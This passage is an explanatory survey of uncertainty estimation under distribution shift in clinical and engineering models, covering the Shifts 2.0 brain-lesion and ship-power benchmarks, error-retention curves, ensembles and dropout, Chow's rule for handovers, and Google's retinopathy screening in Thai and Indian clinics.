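A model that stays confident on shifted data gives no such warning. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease from the laboratory results and medical history of patients at a hospital in Vellore, India. All five had an AUROC of 1.00 on the 61 test patients from that hospital. Their conformal sets, which were meant to contain the right answer for 90% of patients, did so for 80% to 98% of these test patients, but for only 21% to 25% of patients from a hospital in Boston.

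The Boston data were a poor substitute for data from a real deployment. They came from a demonstration sample of 100 patients, released for software development and workshops, of whom 97 had the necessary blood test. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from Vellore. The disease was also much rarer, at 24% instead of 62.5%. Eniolade therefore calls the comparison a stress test, not an external validation.

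The logistic regression model gave every Boston patient a prediction set with exactly one answer. Its coverage was 23.7%, the same as the share of patients who were ill, and its expected calibration error was 0.76. A model that declared everyone ill with near certainty would produce the same set size, coverage and calibration error. The model's AUROC was only 0.485, even though its inputs included creatinine, the blood measurement that largely determined who counted as ill in the Boston data. This result suggests a mismatch in how the inputs were prepared as much as a difference between the patients.

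The conformal sets would not have helped a hospital catch this mistake before relying on the model. They almost never contained both answers, so a rule that deferred only the cases where they did would have passed nearly every wrong prediction. Checking the model against a few dozen confirmed diagnoses from Boston would have exposed the problem.

Local diagnoses can also restore the guarantee, because new calibration cases from the hospital's own patients are exchangeable with later cases until something changes again. The number of cases needed depends on the target. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the coverage a hospital gets typically varies by about 3 percentage points from one calibration set to another. To set a threshold that misses no more than one cancer in 1,000, a laboratory needs at least 999 confirmed cancers from its own scanner.

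## Scoring error and uncertainty together in brain scans and ship engines

One model may make fewer errors while another gives better warning of its errors. Malinin and colleagues built *Shifts 2.0* to score both properties with one number. The benchmark has two tasks in which errors have serious consequences: outlining multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans and predicting how much engine power a cargo ship needs.

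Each task has training data, a development set for choosing settings and an evaluation set for the final score. Both the development and evaluation sets have an in-domain part and a shifted part. The two shifted parts differ from each other, so tuning a model to the first shift doesn't guarantee success on the second. The model gets no labels marking which cases are shifted. Malinin and colleagues chose ensembles as their baseline partly because, unlike invariant risk minimisation, they need no information about the shift.

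### Brain scans from six places

Multiple sclerosis damages the insulation around nerve fibres and leaves lesions in the brain's white matter. Doctors diagnose and monitor it with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), but marking every lesion by hand is slow, and experts disagree about their outlines. A model can mark the lesions by classifying each voxel, a three-dimensional pixel, as lesion or not.

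| Place | Role | Scanner | Field strength | Annotators | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rennes | In-domain | Siemens Verio | 3 T | 7 | 15 |
| Bordeaux | In-domain | GE Discovery | 3 T | 7 | 8 |
| Lyon | In-domain | Siemens Aera, Philips Ingenia | 1.5 T, 3 T | 7 | 29 |
| Best | In-domain | Philips Medical | 3 T | 2 | 21 |
| Ljubljana | Shifted development | Siemens Magnetom Trio | 3 T | 3 | 25 |
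| Lausanne | Shifted evaluation | Siemens Magnetom Trio | 3 T | 2 | 74 |

The benchmark uses only 33 of its 73 in-domain scans for training. Both shifted sites use a scanner model absent from the training data and have their own annotators and labelling guidelines, so the equipment and the labelling change at the same time. The benchmark does not test an unfamiliar field strength, since most training scans also came from 3-tesla magnets.

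The patients differ too. *Structural-based uncertainty in deep learning across anatomical scales* (Molchanova, Raina and colleagues, 2025) reports a median lesion volume of 12.5 ml per training scan, but 2.7 ml at the two shifted sites combined. The Lausanne scans are private because patients there can withdraw their data at any time, so developers submit their software and the organisers run it on the scans.

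### A Dice score that does not reward severe disease

Researchers usually measure the overlap between a model's outline and the experts' outline with the Dice score:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of lesion voxels the model found, $FN$ the number it missed and $FP$ the number of healthy voxels it marked as lesion. A perfect outline scores 1. But the score tends to be higher for patients with more lesions, even if the model works equally well on everyone.

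Suppose two scans have 10 million voxels each, including the empty space around the head. One patient has 5,000 lesion voxels and the other 40,000. In both scans the model finds 80% of the lesion voxels and wrongly marks about 2,000 others. The first patient's Dice score is $8{,}000/(8{,}000+2{,}000+1{,}000) = 0.73$, and the second's is $64{,}000/(64{,}000+2{,}000+8{,}000) = 0.86$. False positives lower the score more when there are few true positives, which is also why the sepsis model's positive predictive value depended on how common sepsis was.

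The normalised Dice score multiplies $FP$ by a factor $k$ for each patient:

$$k = h\left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right)$$

Here $h$ is the patient's ratio of lesion to other voxels, and $r$ is a reference share of lesion voxels, which the benchmark sets at 0.1%. Scaling the false positives by $k$ gives the precision the model would have if every patient had that share of lesion voxels. For the first patient, $k$ is about 0.5, so the 2,000 false positives count as 1,000. For the second, $k$ is about 4, so the 2,000 false positives count as 8,000, and both patients now score 0.80.

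Raina, Molchanova and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Bias in the Dice Similarity Coefficient*, tested the correction on 59 scans. For one network, it lowered the rank correlation between a patient's score and the share of lesion voxels from 0.48 to 0.06. The correction is less reliable under shift. Malinin and colleagues found that it lowered the correlation only from 0.57 to 0.46 on the Ljubljana scans, so differences between scores there and elsewhere still partly reflect how much disease the patients had.

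### The error-retention curve

Malinin and colleagues score errors and uncertainty together with an error-retention curve. They replace a model's predictions with the correct answers, in order from most to least uncertain. After each step they calculate the average error over the whole dataset, counting the replaced predictions as having no error. The area under the curve is called R-AUC, and lower is better.

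Suppose a model makes four predictions with squared errors of 9, 4, 1 and 0. The table gives the average error for three ways its uncertainty estimates might order the predictions.

| Share of predictions kept | Largest error first | Random order, on average | Smallest error first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.88 | 2.25 |
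| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R-AUC | 0.81 | 1.75 | 2.69 |

If we connect the points with straight lines, the area for the best order is $0.25 \times (3.5/2 + 1.25 + 0.25 + 0) = 0.81$. Suppose a second model has squared errors half as large but uninformative uncertainty estimates. Its curve is a straight line from 1.75 to 0, with an area of 0.875. The first model therefore scores better, even though its average error is twice as large.

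Whether it is the better choice depends on how many cases people can check. In a large dataset with the same mix of errors, the first model has the lower combined error only if people take over at least 24% of the cases. If they can take over just 5%, the average error is 3.05 with the first model and 1.66 with the second. R-AUC averages over all possible workloads, including many that a hospital could never staff, so Malinin and colleagues recommend also looking at one point on the curve, such as where 95% of predictions are kept.

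In the brain scans, correct labels replace the model's predictions one voxel at a time, starting with the most uncertain. The normalised Dice score rises towards 1 as they do, and R-AUC is the area between the resulting curve and a horizontal line at 1. According to the Shifts Challenge's *Track 1* page, the competition based on the data counts only foreground voxels. Otherwise, the many easy voxels outside the brain would make almost any uncertainty estimate look good.

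### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture but different random seeds. The seeds affect the starting weights and the order of the training examples, among other things, so the networks end up with different weights. They usually agree on familiar inputs, because the training data constrained them all in the same way, but are more likely to disagree on unfamiliar ones.

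Monte Carlo dropout produces varied predictions from a single network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, which discourages it from relying too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. If they leave it on, repeated runs on the same scan give different outputs, and the spread serves as an uncertainty estimate. This avoids training several networks, but each prediction still takes several runs. *Exploring Uncertainty Measures in Deep Networks for Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Detection* (Nair, Precup and colleagues, 2018) was an early application of the method to multiple sclerosis.

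When the answer is a number, such as engine power, each of the $M$ members can predict both a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. The total variance is the sum of the noise and disagreement terms from the example of the cyclist on ice:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{noise in the data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. To derive this, imagine picking a member at random and drawing a value from its prediction. The average square of that value is the average of $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$. Subtracting $\bar\mu^2$ gives the variance, and the average of $\mu_m^2$ minus $\bar\mu^2$ is the variance of the means. A single ordinary network has only the first term, so it can't express epistemic uncertainty.

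For lesions, Malinin and colleagues measured an ensemble's uncertainty at each voxel by how much its networks disagreed. They measured a single network's uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the predicted probability is 50%. The difference in R-AUC between the two may therefore depend partly on the uncertainty measure and not only on the number of networks.

### Earlier and later tests of uncertainty under shift

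A large comparison of uncertainty methods also supported the choice of ensembles. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested the methods on data that they shifted step by step. They rotated handwritten digits, distorted photographs in 16 ways at five intensities, and randomly replaced values in advertising records. They also tested the methods on text and genomic data.

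Ovadia and colleagues found that accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both got worse as the shift grew, whichever method they used. Ensembles of ten networks usually did best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. To check whether size alone explained the ensembles' advantage, the researchers doubled the number of filters in single networks, but these did no better under medium or strong shift.

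Temperature scaling, a popular technique, did well on in-domain data but poorly under shift. It divides a network's raw outputs by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. Suppose a network is 95% confident but correct 90% of the time, so the constant lowers its confidence to about 90%. If a shift then reduces accuracy to 60% but barely changes the raw outputs, the network's scaled confidence stays at about 90%. On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

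Other methods did better than ensembles on some tests. On the digits, variational inference performed best under shift. It learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, but it was hard to train on larger datasets. On the advertising data, dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles once the researchers randomised more than 60% of the values.

According to a literature review by Molchanova and colleagues, later work in medicine has mostly confirmed the advantage of ensembles over dropout, though ensembles require more computation. But ensembles of independently trained networks may not be the best kind. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026), an ensemble method called DICE separated correct from incorrect slide diagnoses better than dropout or a standard deep ensemble when the patient cohort changed.

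### Results on the brain scans

Malinin and colleagues tested two architectures, the U-Net and the UNETR. The U-Net is a convolutional network that compresses the scan and then restores it to full size. The UNETR replaces the first half of the U-Net with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the scan directly. Each ensemble in the table has five members or, for dropout, five runs of one network. All values are percentages.

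| Model | In-domain development, Dice | Ljubljana, Dice | In-domain evaluation, Dice | Lausanne, Dice | Ljubljana, R-AUC | Lausanne, R-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single U-Net | 68.5 | 49.3 | 67.6 | 55.8 | 7.84 | 9.87 |
| Single U-Net trained with dropout | 59.7 | 48.4 | 63.9 | 54.4 | 8.76 | 9.71 |
| Single UNETR | 71.2 | 51.6 | 69.3 | 56.8 | 6.17 | 6.47 |
| U-Net ensemble | 69.7 | 50.9 | 68.9 | 57.5 | 4.66 | 7.40 |
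| Dropout ensemble | 60.7 | 44.7 | 61.8 | 50.1 | 6.77 | 7.89 |
| UNETR ensemble | 72.5 | 53.5 | 71.4 | 59.5 | 1.52 | 2.88 |

The single U-Net's normalised Dice score was 19 points lower at Ljubljana than on the in-domain development scans, and 12 points lower at Lausanne than on the in-domain evaluation scans. The UNETR ensemble had the best scores on every set of scans, but its Dice score fell by almost the same amounts. Its advantage was much larger in R-AUC, where lower is better. At Lausanne, its R-AUC was less than a third of the single U-Net's, while its Dice score was only about 4 points higher.

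On the Ljubljana scans, leaving dropout on during prediction lowered the Dice score from 48.4% to 44.7% but improved R-AUC from 8.76 to 6.77. The predictions got worse, but their uncertainty better indicated where the errors were. The ordinary U-Net ensemble was better by both measures, so a hospital would still have no reason to choose this model.

Choosing between the U-Net ensemble and the single UNETR is harder. At Ljubljana, the single UNETR was slightly more accurate and the U-Net ensemble had the better R-AUC. At Lausanne, both rankings were reversed, although the two sites used the same scanner model. A hospital that had picked the U-Net ensemble for its R-AUC at Ljubljana would have found it worse by that measure at Lausanne.

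The models were much worse at finding individual lesions, which doctors need to count. Malinin and colleagues scored this with the Dice formula, but counted whole lesions instead of voxels. A predicted lesion was correct only if it and a real lesion shared more than half of the voxels they covered together. The UNETR ensemble scored 35.6% on in-domain evaluation scans, 18.9% at Lausanne and 15.8% at Ljubljana. The scores were low partly because a small error at the border can disqualify a small lesion.

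### How much of the loss comes from the new hospital?

Malinin and colleagues chose Ljubljana because it was the hardest place to generalise to. They had trained five ensembles, each leaving out a different one of the five places with public data. The ensemble trained without Ljubljana scored 50.9% on scans from Ljubljana, and the one trained without Best scored 58.4% on scans from Best. But the three ensembles that each left out a French city scored between 70% and 73% on scans from that city, higher than they scored on in-domain test scans.

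An unfamiliar hospital therefore does not always cause a loss. When the researchers left out one French city, the training data still included scans from the other two, outlined by the same team of seven annotators, but when they left out Best or Ljubljana, no scans from that place's annotators remained. The pattern could come from differences in annotation or in scanners, and the benchmark can't separate the two. *Self-Supervised Multi-Stage Domain Unlearning for White-Matter Lesion Segmentation* (2026) reports the same limitation in its own comparison of four datasets, whose annotators used different tools and protocols.

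Ljubljana's scans may also be inherently harder. An ensemble trained only on scans from Ljubljana scored 57% there, 6 points more than the ensemble trained on the other four places. The training set was small, so more local data might have raised the score. Unclear lesions are unlikely to explain the low score, because the experts at Ljubljana agreed with one another better than those elsewhere, with an ordinary Dice score of 0.78 compared with 0.71 in France and 0.63 at Best.

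Adjusting the model's threshold can recover some of the loss. The model marks a voxel as a lesion when the predicted probability exceeds this threshold, and the best value can differ between hospitals. An ensemble trained on scans from Rennes scored 36% at Ljubljana with the threshold that worked best at Rennes, and 47% with one chosen on labelled scans from Ljubljana. An ensemble trained at Lyon gained 10 points, but those trained at Bordeaux and Best gained 0 and 1. Changing the threshold takes much less work than retraining the network, though it still requires some local scans with expert outlines.

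### Predicting a ship's engine power

The second task uses measurements that sensors on a merchant ship recorded every minute over four years. A model must predict the power at the engine's shaft from the ship's speed, its draught (how deep it sits in the water), the weather and the time since its last hull cleaning. The data come from DeepSea, a company that uses such predictions to plan routes. A model that underestimates the power could leave a ship short of fuel at sea, or recommend a speed that is dangerous in a storm.

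Marine growth on the hull increases drag, so over time the ship needs more power to hold the same speed in the same weather. This is concept shift unless the model can estimate the growth from the time since cleaning. Even then, the model has to extrapolate, because the shifted test records are later than the training records. Sensors also drift out of calibration. The training data include only winds below 19 knots, while the shifted evaluation set has winds from 19 to 40 knots. Wind is a proxy for sea conditions that no sensor measured. Since the shifted records are both later and windier, we can't tell from the results which change did more harm.

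Real voyages are also a limited test because captains seldom sail fast in severe weather. A network can learn a shortcut that links high speed with calm seas, and test data from the same ship can't expose it. But route-planning software considers many combinations of speed and weather. If the network greatly underestimates the power needed for one of them, the software may choose it for that reason.

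DeepSea's researchers therefore wrote a physics simulation that calculates power from the resistance of the hull, wind, waves and marine growth. They used it to generate 2.5 million records in which speed, wind, wave height and other inputs vary independently and uniformly across their ranges, so rare combinations appear as often as ordinary ones.

They compared three kinds of neural network against a "symbolic" model, which is a network with known physics built in, such as the rule that power rises with the cube of speed. The table gives results for ensembles of ten models. Errors are root mean squared errors in kilowatts, and R-AUC is in units of 100,000 kW².

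| Ensemble | Real, in-domain | Real, shifted | Simulated, all combinations | R-AUC, real | R-AUC, simulated, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 1,264 | 1,928 | 1,427 | 9.52 | 4.20 |
| Dropout | 1,248 | 1,925 | 1,498 | 9.28 | 4.97 |
| Variational inference | 1,243 | 1,895 | 1,446 | 9.13 | 4.32 |
| Symbolic | 1,393 | 2,341 | 1,204 | 13.56 | 4.41 |

The symbolic model was the least accurate on real data and the most accurate on the simulated combinations. Simulation alone does not explain the reversal, because the symbolic model was again the least accurate when the researchers kept the conditions of the ship's real voyages and simulated only the power. It was the most accurate only when all combinations were equally common, which suggests that the neural networks had relied on patterns in how the ship usually sailed.

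The real data don't support Malinin and colleagues' conclusion that the symbolic model fails less badly in unfamiliar situations. From the in-domain to the shifted records, the symbolic model's error rose by 68%, compared with 52% for variational inference. The simulated test may also favour the symbolic model, because the simulation that supplied the correct answers follows similar physics. And since the inputs vary independently, some simulated records describe physically impossible conditions, such as a gale over a flat sea, where accuracy is of no use to a captain.

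On the simulated combinations, the ordinary networks had a slightly better R-AUC than the symbolic model despite their larger errors, because their uncertainty better indicated where those errors were. The difference was small compared with the variation between training runs. It is also unclear how a route planner should use the uncertainty. The planner could add a safety margin to uncertain predictions so that it avoids them, but the benchmark does not test any such rule.

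### What R-AUC leaves out

R-AUC counts no error on cases handed to a person. If people make the same average error on every kind of case, including their errors adds the same area to each model's curve and doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change if people struggle with the same cases as the model. In the example with four predictions, suppose a person has a squared error of 4 on the hardest case and 0 on the rest. The area rises from 0.81 to 1.69 for the model with perfect ordering, but only from 0.875 to 1.375 for the more accurate model with uninformative uncertainty, which now scores better.

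*Deep EM with Hierarchical Latent Label Modelling for Multi-Site Prostate Lesion Segmentation* (2026) avoids the assumption because it removes uncertain voxels instead of correcting them, and scores only the remaining ones. In the same example, removing the error of 9 gives an average of $5/3 = 1.67$ instead of 1.25. This score measures how reliable the model is on the part it handles alone, but not what happens to the rest.

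Most of the retention curve for brain scans covers more relabelling than an expert could realistically do. A brain contains more than a million voxels of 1 mm³, so correcting the most uncertain 1% means relabelling at least 10,000 voxels, or 10 ml. The median patient at the shifted locations had 2.7 ml of lesions, so an expert willing to relabel that many voxels could instead have outlined every lesion by hand.

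R-AUC also depends only on the order of the uncertainties. If a new scanner made every uncertainty estimate ten times smaller, R-AUC would stay the same, but a hospital that refers voxels above a fixed threshold would refer far fewer. Malinin and colleagues also acknowledge that any fixed benchmark covers particular samples, so a model may do well on it by luck and then fail in use. The lesion task, for example, has only two shifted locations.

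### From uncertain voxels to uncertain lesions

Averaging the uncertainty of a lesion's voxels is a poor way for a doctor to judge whether the lesion is real. Uncertainty is usually highest at the border, where even experts disagree, and small lesions are nearly all border. A cube of 3 by 3 by 3 voxels has 96% of its voxels on the surface, compared with 49% for a cube of 10 by 10 by 10. The average can therefore make a small but real lesion look doubtful.

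Molchanova and colleagues compare whole outlines instead. Let $L$ be a lesion that the ensemble predicts and $L_m$ the lesion from member $m$ that overlaps it most. The uncertainty is

$$1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\text{IoU}(L, L_m)$$

where IoU, intersection over union, is the number of voxels in both outlines divided by the number in either. If all five members find a lesion and each overlap is 0.8, its uncertainty is 0.2. If three members find it with an overlap of 0.9 and two find nothing, the uncertainty is 0.46.

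Several of the same researchers had introduced this measure in *Novel structural-scale uncertainty measures and error retention curves* (2022) and tested it on 58 patients. The 2025 study used data from 444 patients, including the Shifts scans, and added a measure for the whole patient. Both measures identified errors better than averages of voxel uncertainty. Molchanova and colleagues add that in their earlier research, more elaborate disagreement measures, including the one in *Shifts 2.0*, had no significant advantage over simpler ones.

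A correct prediction can still have high uncertainty. In *Explaining Uncertainty in Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation Beyond Prediction Errors*, Molchanova, Gordaliza and colleagues (2025) studied lesions in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. These lesions can be only a few voxels across. They trained an ensemble on patients from Basel and also tested it on 43 patients from Lausanne. A lesion's uncertainty was strongly related to its size, its shape and how much it involved the cortex. Experts said similar features made them less confident too, so they may be least reliable on the lesions a model would refer to them. If uncertainty mostly reflects lesion size, a hospital should check whether uncertainty detects errors better than simply flagging small lesions.

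Studies of other diseases also found that uncertainty rises with error. In *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), brain tumours with higher uncertainty had lower Dice scores, and this held when the researchers changed their definition of a bad outline. *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* (2026) reports that disagreement-type uncertainty reliably identified misclassified voxels in whole-body scans.

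When the shift is severe, the relationship between uncertainty and error may be too weak to act on. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports that strong noise, blur and loss of resolution reduced the Dice score from 0.764 to 0.186, and the AUROC for telling wrong pixels from correct ones from 0.765 to 0.655. Since 0.5 is chance, the advantage over guessing fell by 42%, though the paper describes the drop in AUROC as only 14%. Referring uncertain pixels helped little because most of the pixels were wrong. The paper recommends that staff review whole images instead of single pixels when this AUROC falls below about 0.70. They would need some correctly labelled images to measure it.

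There is still little evidence on whether such estimates improve doctors' decisions. The literature review by Molchanova, Gordaliza and colleagues describes a 2024 study in which clinicians preferred a simple yes-or-no warning for each structure, with voxel-level detail available when they needed it. The study did not measure whether the warnings helped clinicians catch errors.

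## Eye screening in Thai clinics and the cost of declining to answer

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, which doctors can often prevent if they find the damage early. Screening staff photograph the retina and look for signs such as blocked or leaking blood vessels. Google developed a system to read these photographs, and its researchers studied what happened in Thai clinics when the system declined to read one.

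### Laboratory accuracy

In 2016, Google researchers reported training a convolutional network on more than 128,000 retinal photographs graded by ophthalmologists. For disease serious enough to need a specialist, its sensitivity was over 96% and its specificity over 93% on two independent test sets, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026). Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.991 on one of those sets.

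Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the images to an ophthalmologist, often in batches covering several weeks. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that results typically came back one to two weeks later. Most nurses felt able to recognise the disease but did not know how to judge its severity. Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

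### Refused photographs in eleven clinics

Over eight months, Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. The system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. The developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject any below a quality threshold, but the nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour.

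There was a medical reason to refuse poor photographs. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that a blur or dark area can hide a part of the eye that matters for the diagnosis. Even before AI was used, *A Model for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Communities in Thailand* (2008) warned that up to 30% of images taken without dilating the pupil may be unreadable. Some of the refused photographs would therefore probably have been unreadable to a human too.

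When the system declined to grade a photograph, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought the eye looked healthy, and some lost time trying to retake or edit the photograph. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral could cause them hardship.

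Slow internet connections added to the delays. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse told the researchers that her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours. But when the system worked, nurses could identify patients who needed a specialist immediately. Some also hoped its results would support their own readings, which doctors tended to dismiss.

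In response, the researchers changed the study's rules. They had eye specialists review each ungradable photograph alongside the patient's medical records first, instead of automatically sending the patient to an ophthalmologist. This avoided some unnecessary trips.

### Chow's rule

Whether a system should answer depends on what a handover costs. Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who derived it for machines that read printed characters, is to answer only if the expected cost of an error is below the cost of handing over. For a patient with probability $p$ of disease, the system should answer if

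$$\min\{\,p\,C_{\text{miss}},\; (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}\,\} < d$$

where $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of missing the disease, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of an unnecessary referral and $d$ the cost of a handover. The first term is the expected cost of answering "healthy", and the second that of answering "ill".

Suppose a missed case carries a penalty of 100 units and an unnecessary referral carries a penalty of 10. The table shows what the rule recommends for 1,000 patients if the penalty for a handover is 1 unit, for example because a specialist can check the photograph online, or 4 units because specialists are scarce.

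| Patients | Risk of disease | Better answer and its expected cost | Handover costs 1 | Handover costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.5% | Healthy, 0.5 | Answer | Answer |
| 200 | 3% | Healthy, 3 | Hand over | Answer |
| 100 | 30% | Ill, 7 | Hand over | Hand over |
| 100 | 95% | Ill, 0.5 | Answer | Answer |

At the higher handover cost, the system hands over 100 patients instead of 300 and misses nine cases instead of three. The six extra missed cases cost 600 units, while handing over the 200 patients with a 3% risk would cost 800.

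If a handover costs 10 units, as much as an unnecessary referral, the rule never recommends one. The better answer is most costly at a risk of 1 in 11, where its expected cost is 9.1. The system should then clear everyone below that risk and refer everyone above it. This is close to the original situation in Thailand, where a refusal sent patients to a specialist just as a positive result did. Having specialists review the photographs first made a handover cheaper than a false alarm, so it became a useful third option. (Google's filter did not itself apply Chow's rule, because it judged the quality of the image and not the cost of each decision.)

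A shift in image quality can increase the number of handovers even if the system behaves correctly. Suppose poor lighting makes a fifth of the photographs in each row of the table unreadable. A calibrated system can then give those 200 patients only the average risk, 13.4%, which is too uncertain for it to answer at either handover cost. Handovers rise from 300 to 440 at the lower cost, and from 100 to 280 at the higher one.

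If the shift instead makes the probabilities wrong, the rule fails. Suppose a new camera hides early signs of disease, and the 600 patients with a stated risk of 0.5% really have a risk of 5%. Clearing each of them carries an expected penalty of 5 units, so the system should hand them all over at either handover penalty. It clears them anyway and misses 30 cases instead of three. Staff can't detect the problem from the number of handovers, because it stays the same.

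### Accuracy in nine Thai clinics

The prospective study that ran alongside this fieldwork gave much more favourable results. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) used the system at nine primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020 and analysed data from 7,651 patients. The system gave results during the visit, and regional retina specialists checked every image for safety. A separate panel of retina specialists supplied the reference diagnoses.

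For sight-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists. Specificity was almost the same, at 95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the specialists. The 95% confidence interval for the system's sensitivity was 87.1% to 95.0%, about the width expected from 200 patients with the disease, so the sensitivity comparison rests on far fewer cases than the total of 7,651.

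The study's 2,412 referrals (31.5% of patients) combine those for signs of disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight. Retinal Physician reports that the system rejected 8% to 39% of images in this trial. A system can have high measured accuracy and still reject many images because sensitivity and specificity are usually calculated only for patients whose images received a grade, so rejecting difficult images can raise both figures.

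Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the system refuses 200 patients' photographs, including those of 30 ill patients. With a sensitivity of 91%, it finds about 64 of the remaining 70. The study would report 91%, although the system has identified only 64 of the 100 ill patients. If specialists see all the refused patients, they can find the 30 who are ill, but if only half of them attend, about 15 of those 30 remain undiagnosed. Sensitivity on graded images is 91% in both cases.

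Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, accepted that the system was accurate but considered several of its benefits unproven. The study had not shown, for example, that immediate results made patients more likely to attend their referrals, or that the system saved staff time. They also warned that the health service might not have enough specialists to treat the additional patients the system found.

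### From American to Indian photographs

A model can misread a clear photograph, which an image-quality filter will let through. To catch these errors, the system needs an uncertainty estimate that still works on shifted data. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) tested several kinds of estimate on retinal photographs in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. Each model predicted whether an eye had at least moderate retinopathy, the level at which international guidelines recommend referral.

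The researchers ranked the images by the entropy of the model's prediction, referred a chosen share, starting with the most uncertain, and measured performance on the rest. This method leaves the referred cases out of the measurement, whereas the error-retention curves in *Shifts 2.0* count them as correct.

In the first test, the models trained on 35,126 photographs from the United States and then graded 2,929 from India, where the patients and cameras were different and the images noisier. The table gives some of the results, and each ensemble in it has three members. The Rank-1 method is a form of variational inference that takes less computation. It learns distributions only for factors that scale the weights, not for every weight.

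| Method | US accuracy, none referred | India accuracy, none referred | India accuracy, 50% referred | India accuracy, 70% referred | India AUROC, none referred | India AUROC, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 88.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 90.3% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Dropout ensemble | 91.6% | 87.6% | 88.0% | 87.7% | 0.94 | 0.62 |
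| Variational inference ensemble | 87.8% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 94.0% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Rank-1 ensemble | 89.3% | 88.3% | 93.5% | 93.8% | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Before any referrals, every method in the table had a higher AUROC in India than in the United States. Nearly all the methods tested also met the British National Health Service's minimum standard for automated screening, 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, on the Indian images. But when the dropout ensemble referred the 70% of images it was most uncertain about, its accuracy on the rest barely changed, so referring images at random would have worked as well. Referral reduced the variational inference ensemble's error rate from 13% to 6%.

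A developer with only US data would probably have chosen the dropout ensemble. It was the most accurate on US images, and referring 70% of them raised its accuracy to 98.4%. The variational inference ensemble was less accurate on US images than even the single network.

Band and colleagues conclude from the falling AUROCs that, in India, referring patients by most methods' uncertainty estimates was no better than referring them at random. This seems too strong for the ordinary ensemble, because its accuracy rose from 87.5% to 90.1%. Accuracy can rise while AUROC falls because AUROC depends on how the model ranks the patients it keeps. If a model keeps 90 healthy patients and ten ill ones and gives all of them a 1% risk, its accuracy is 90% even though it misses all ten ill patients, but its AUROC is 0.5.

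The second test changed the severity of the disease. The models trained on eyes with at most moderate retinopathy, then graded 3,524 eyes with severe or more advanced disease. Most signs were stronger versions of those in the training images, and accuracy on the remaining images rose steadily as the models referred more. A single network with dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half the images, while the ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more.

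Variational inference and the Rank-1 method did poorly under the change in severity. Many of their errors had low uncertainty, including cases where they classified severely diseased eyes as healthy. No method was reliable under both shifts. Dropout worked for the change in severity but not the change of country, and variational inference did the reverse. A hospital can test a method by having specialists grade some local images and seeing whether accuracy rises as the model refers its most uncertain cases.

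### Routine screening in 2025 and 2026

Google's system has since screened more than 600,000 patients in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated it after deployment by comparing its results with US ophthalmologists' grades of photographs from 4,537 randomly selected patients at 45 sites. The photographs of 596 patients (13%) were ungradable. Among the others, the system's sensitivity for severe or more advanced retinopathy was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. The few severe cases it missed were less dangerous because it classified them as moderate and still referred the patients.

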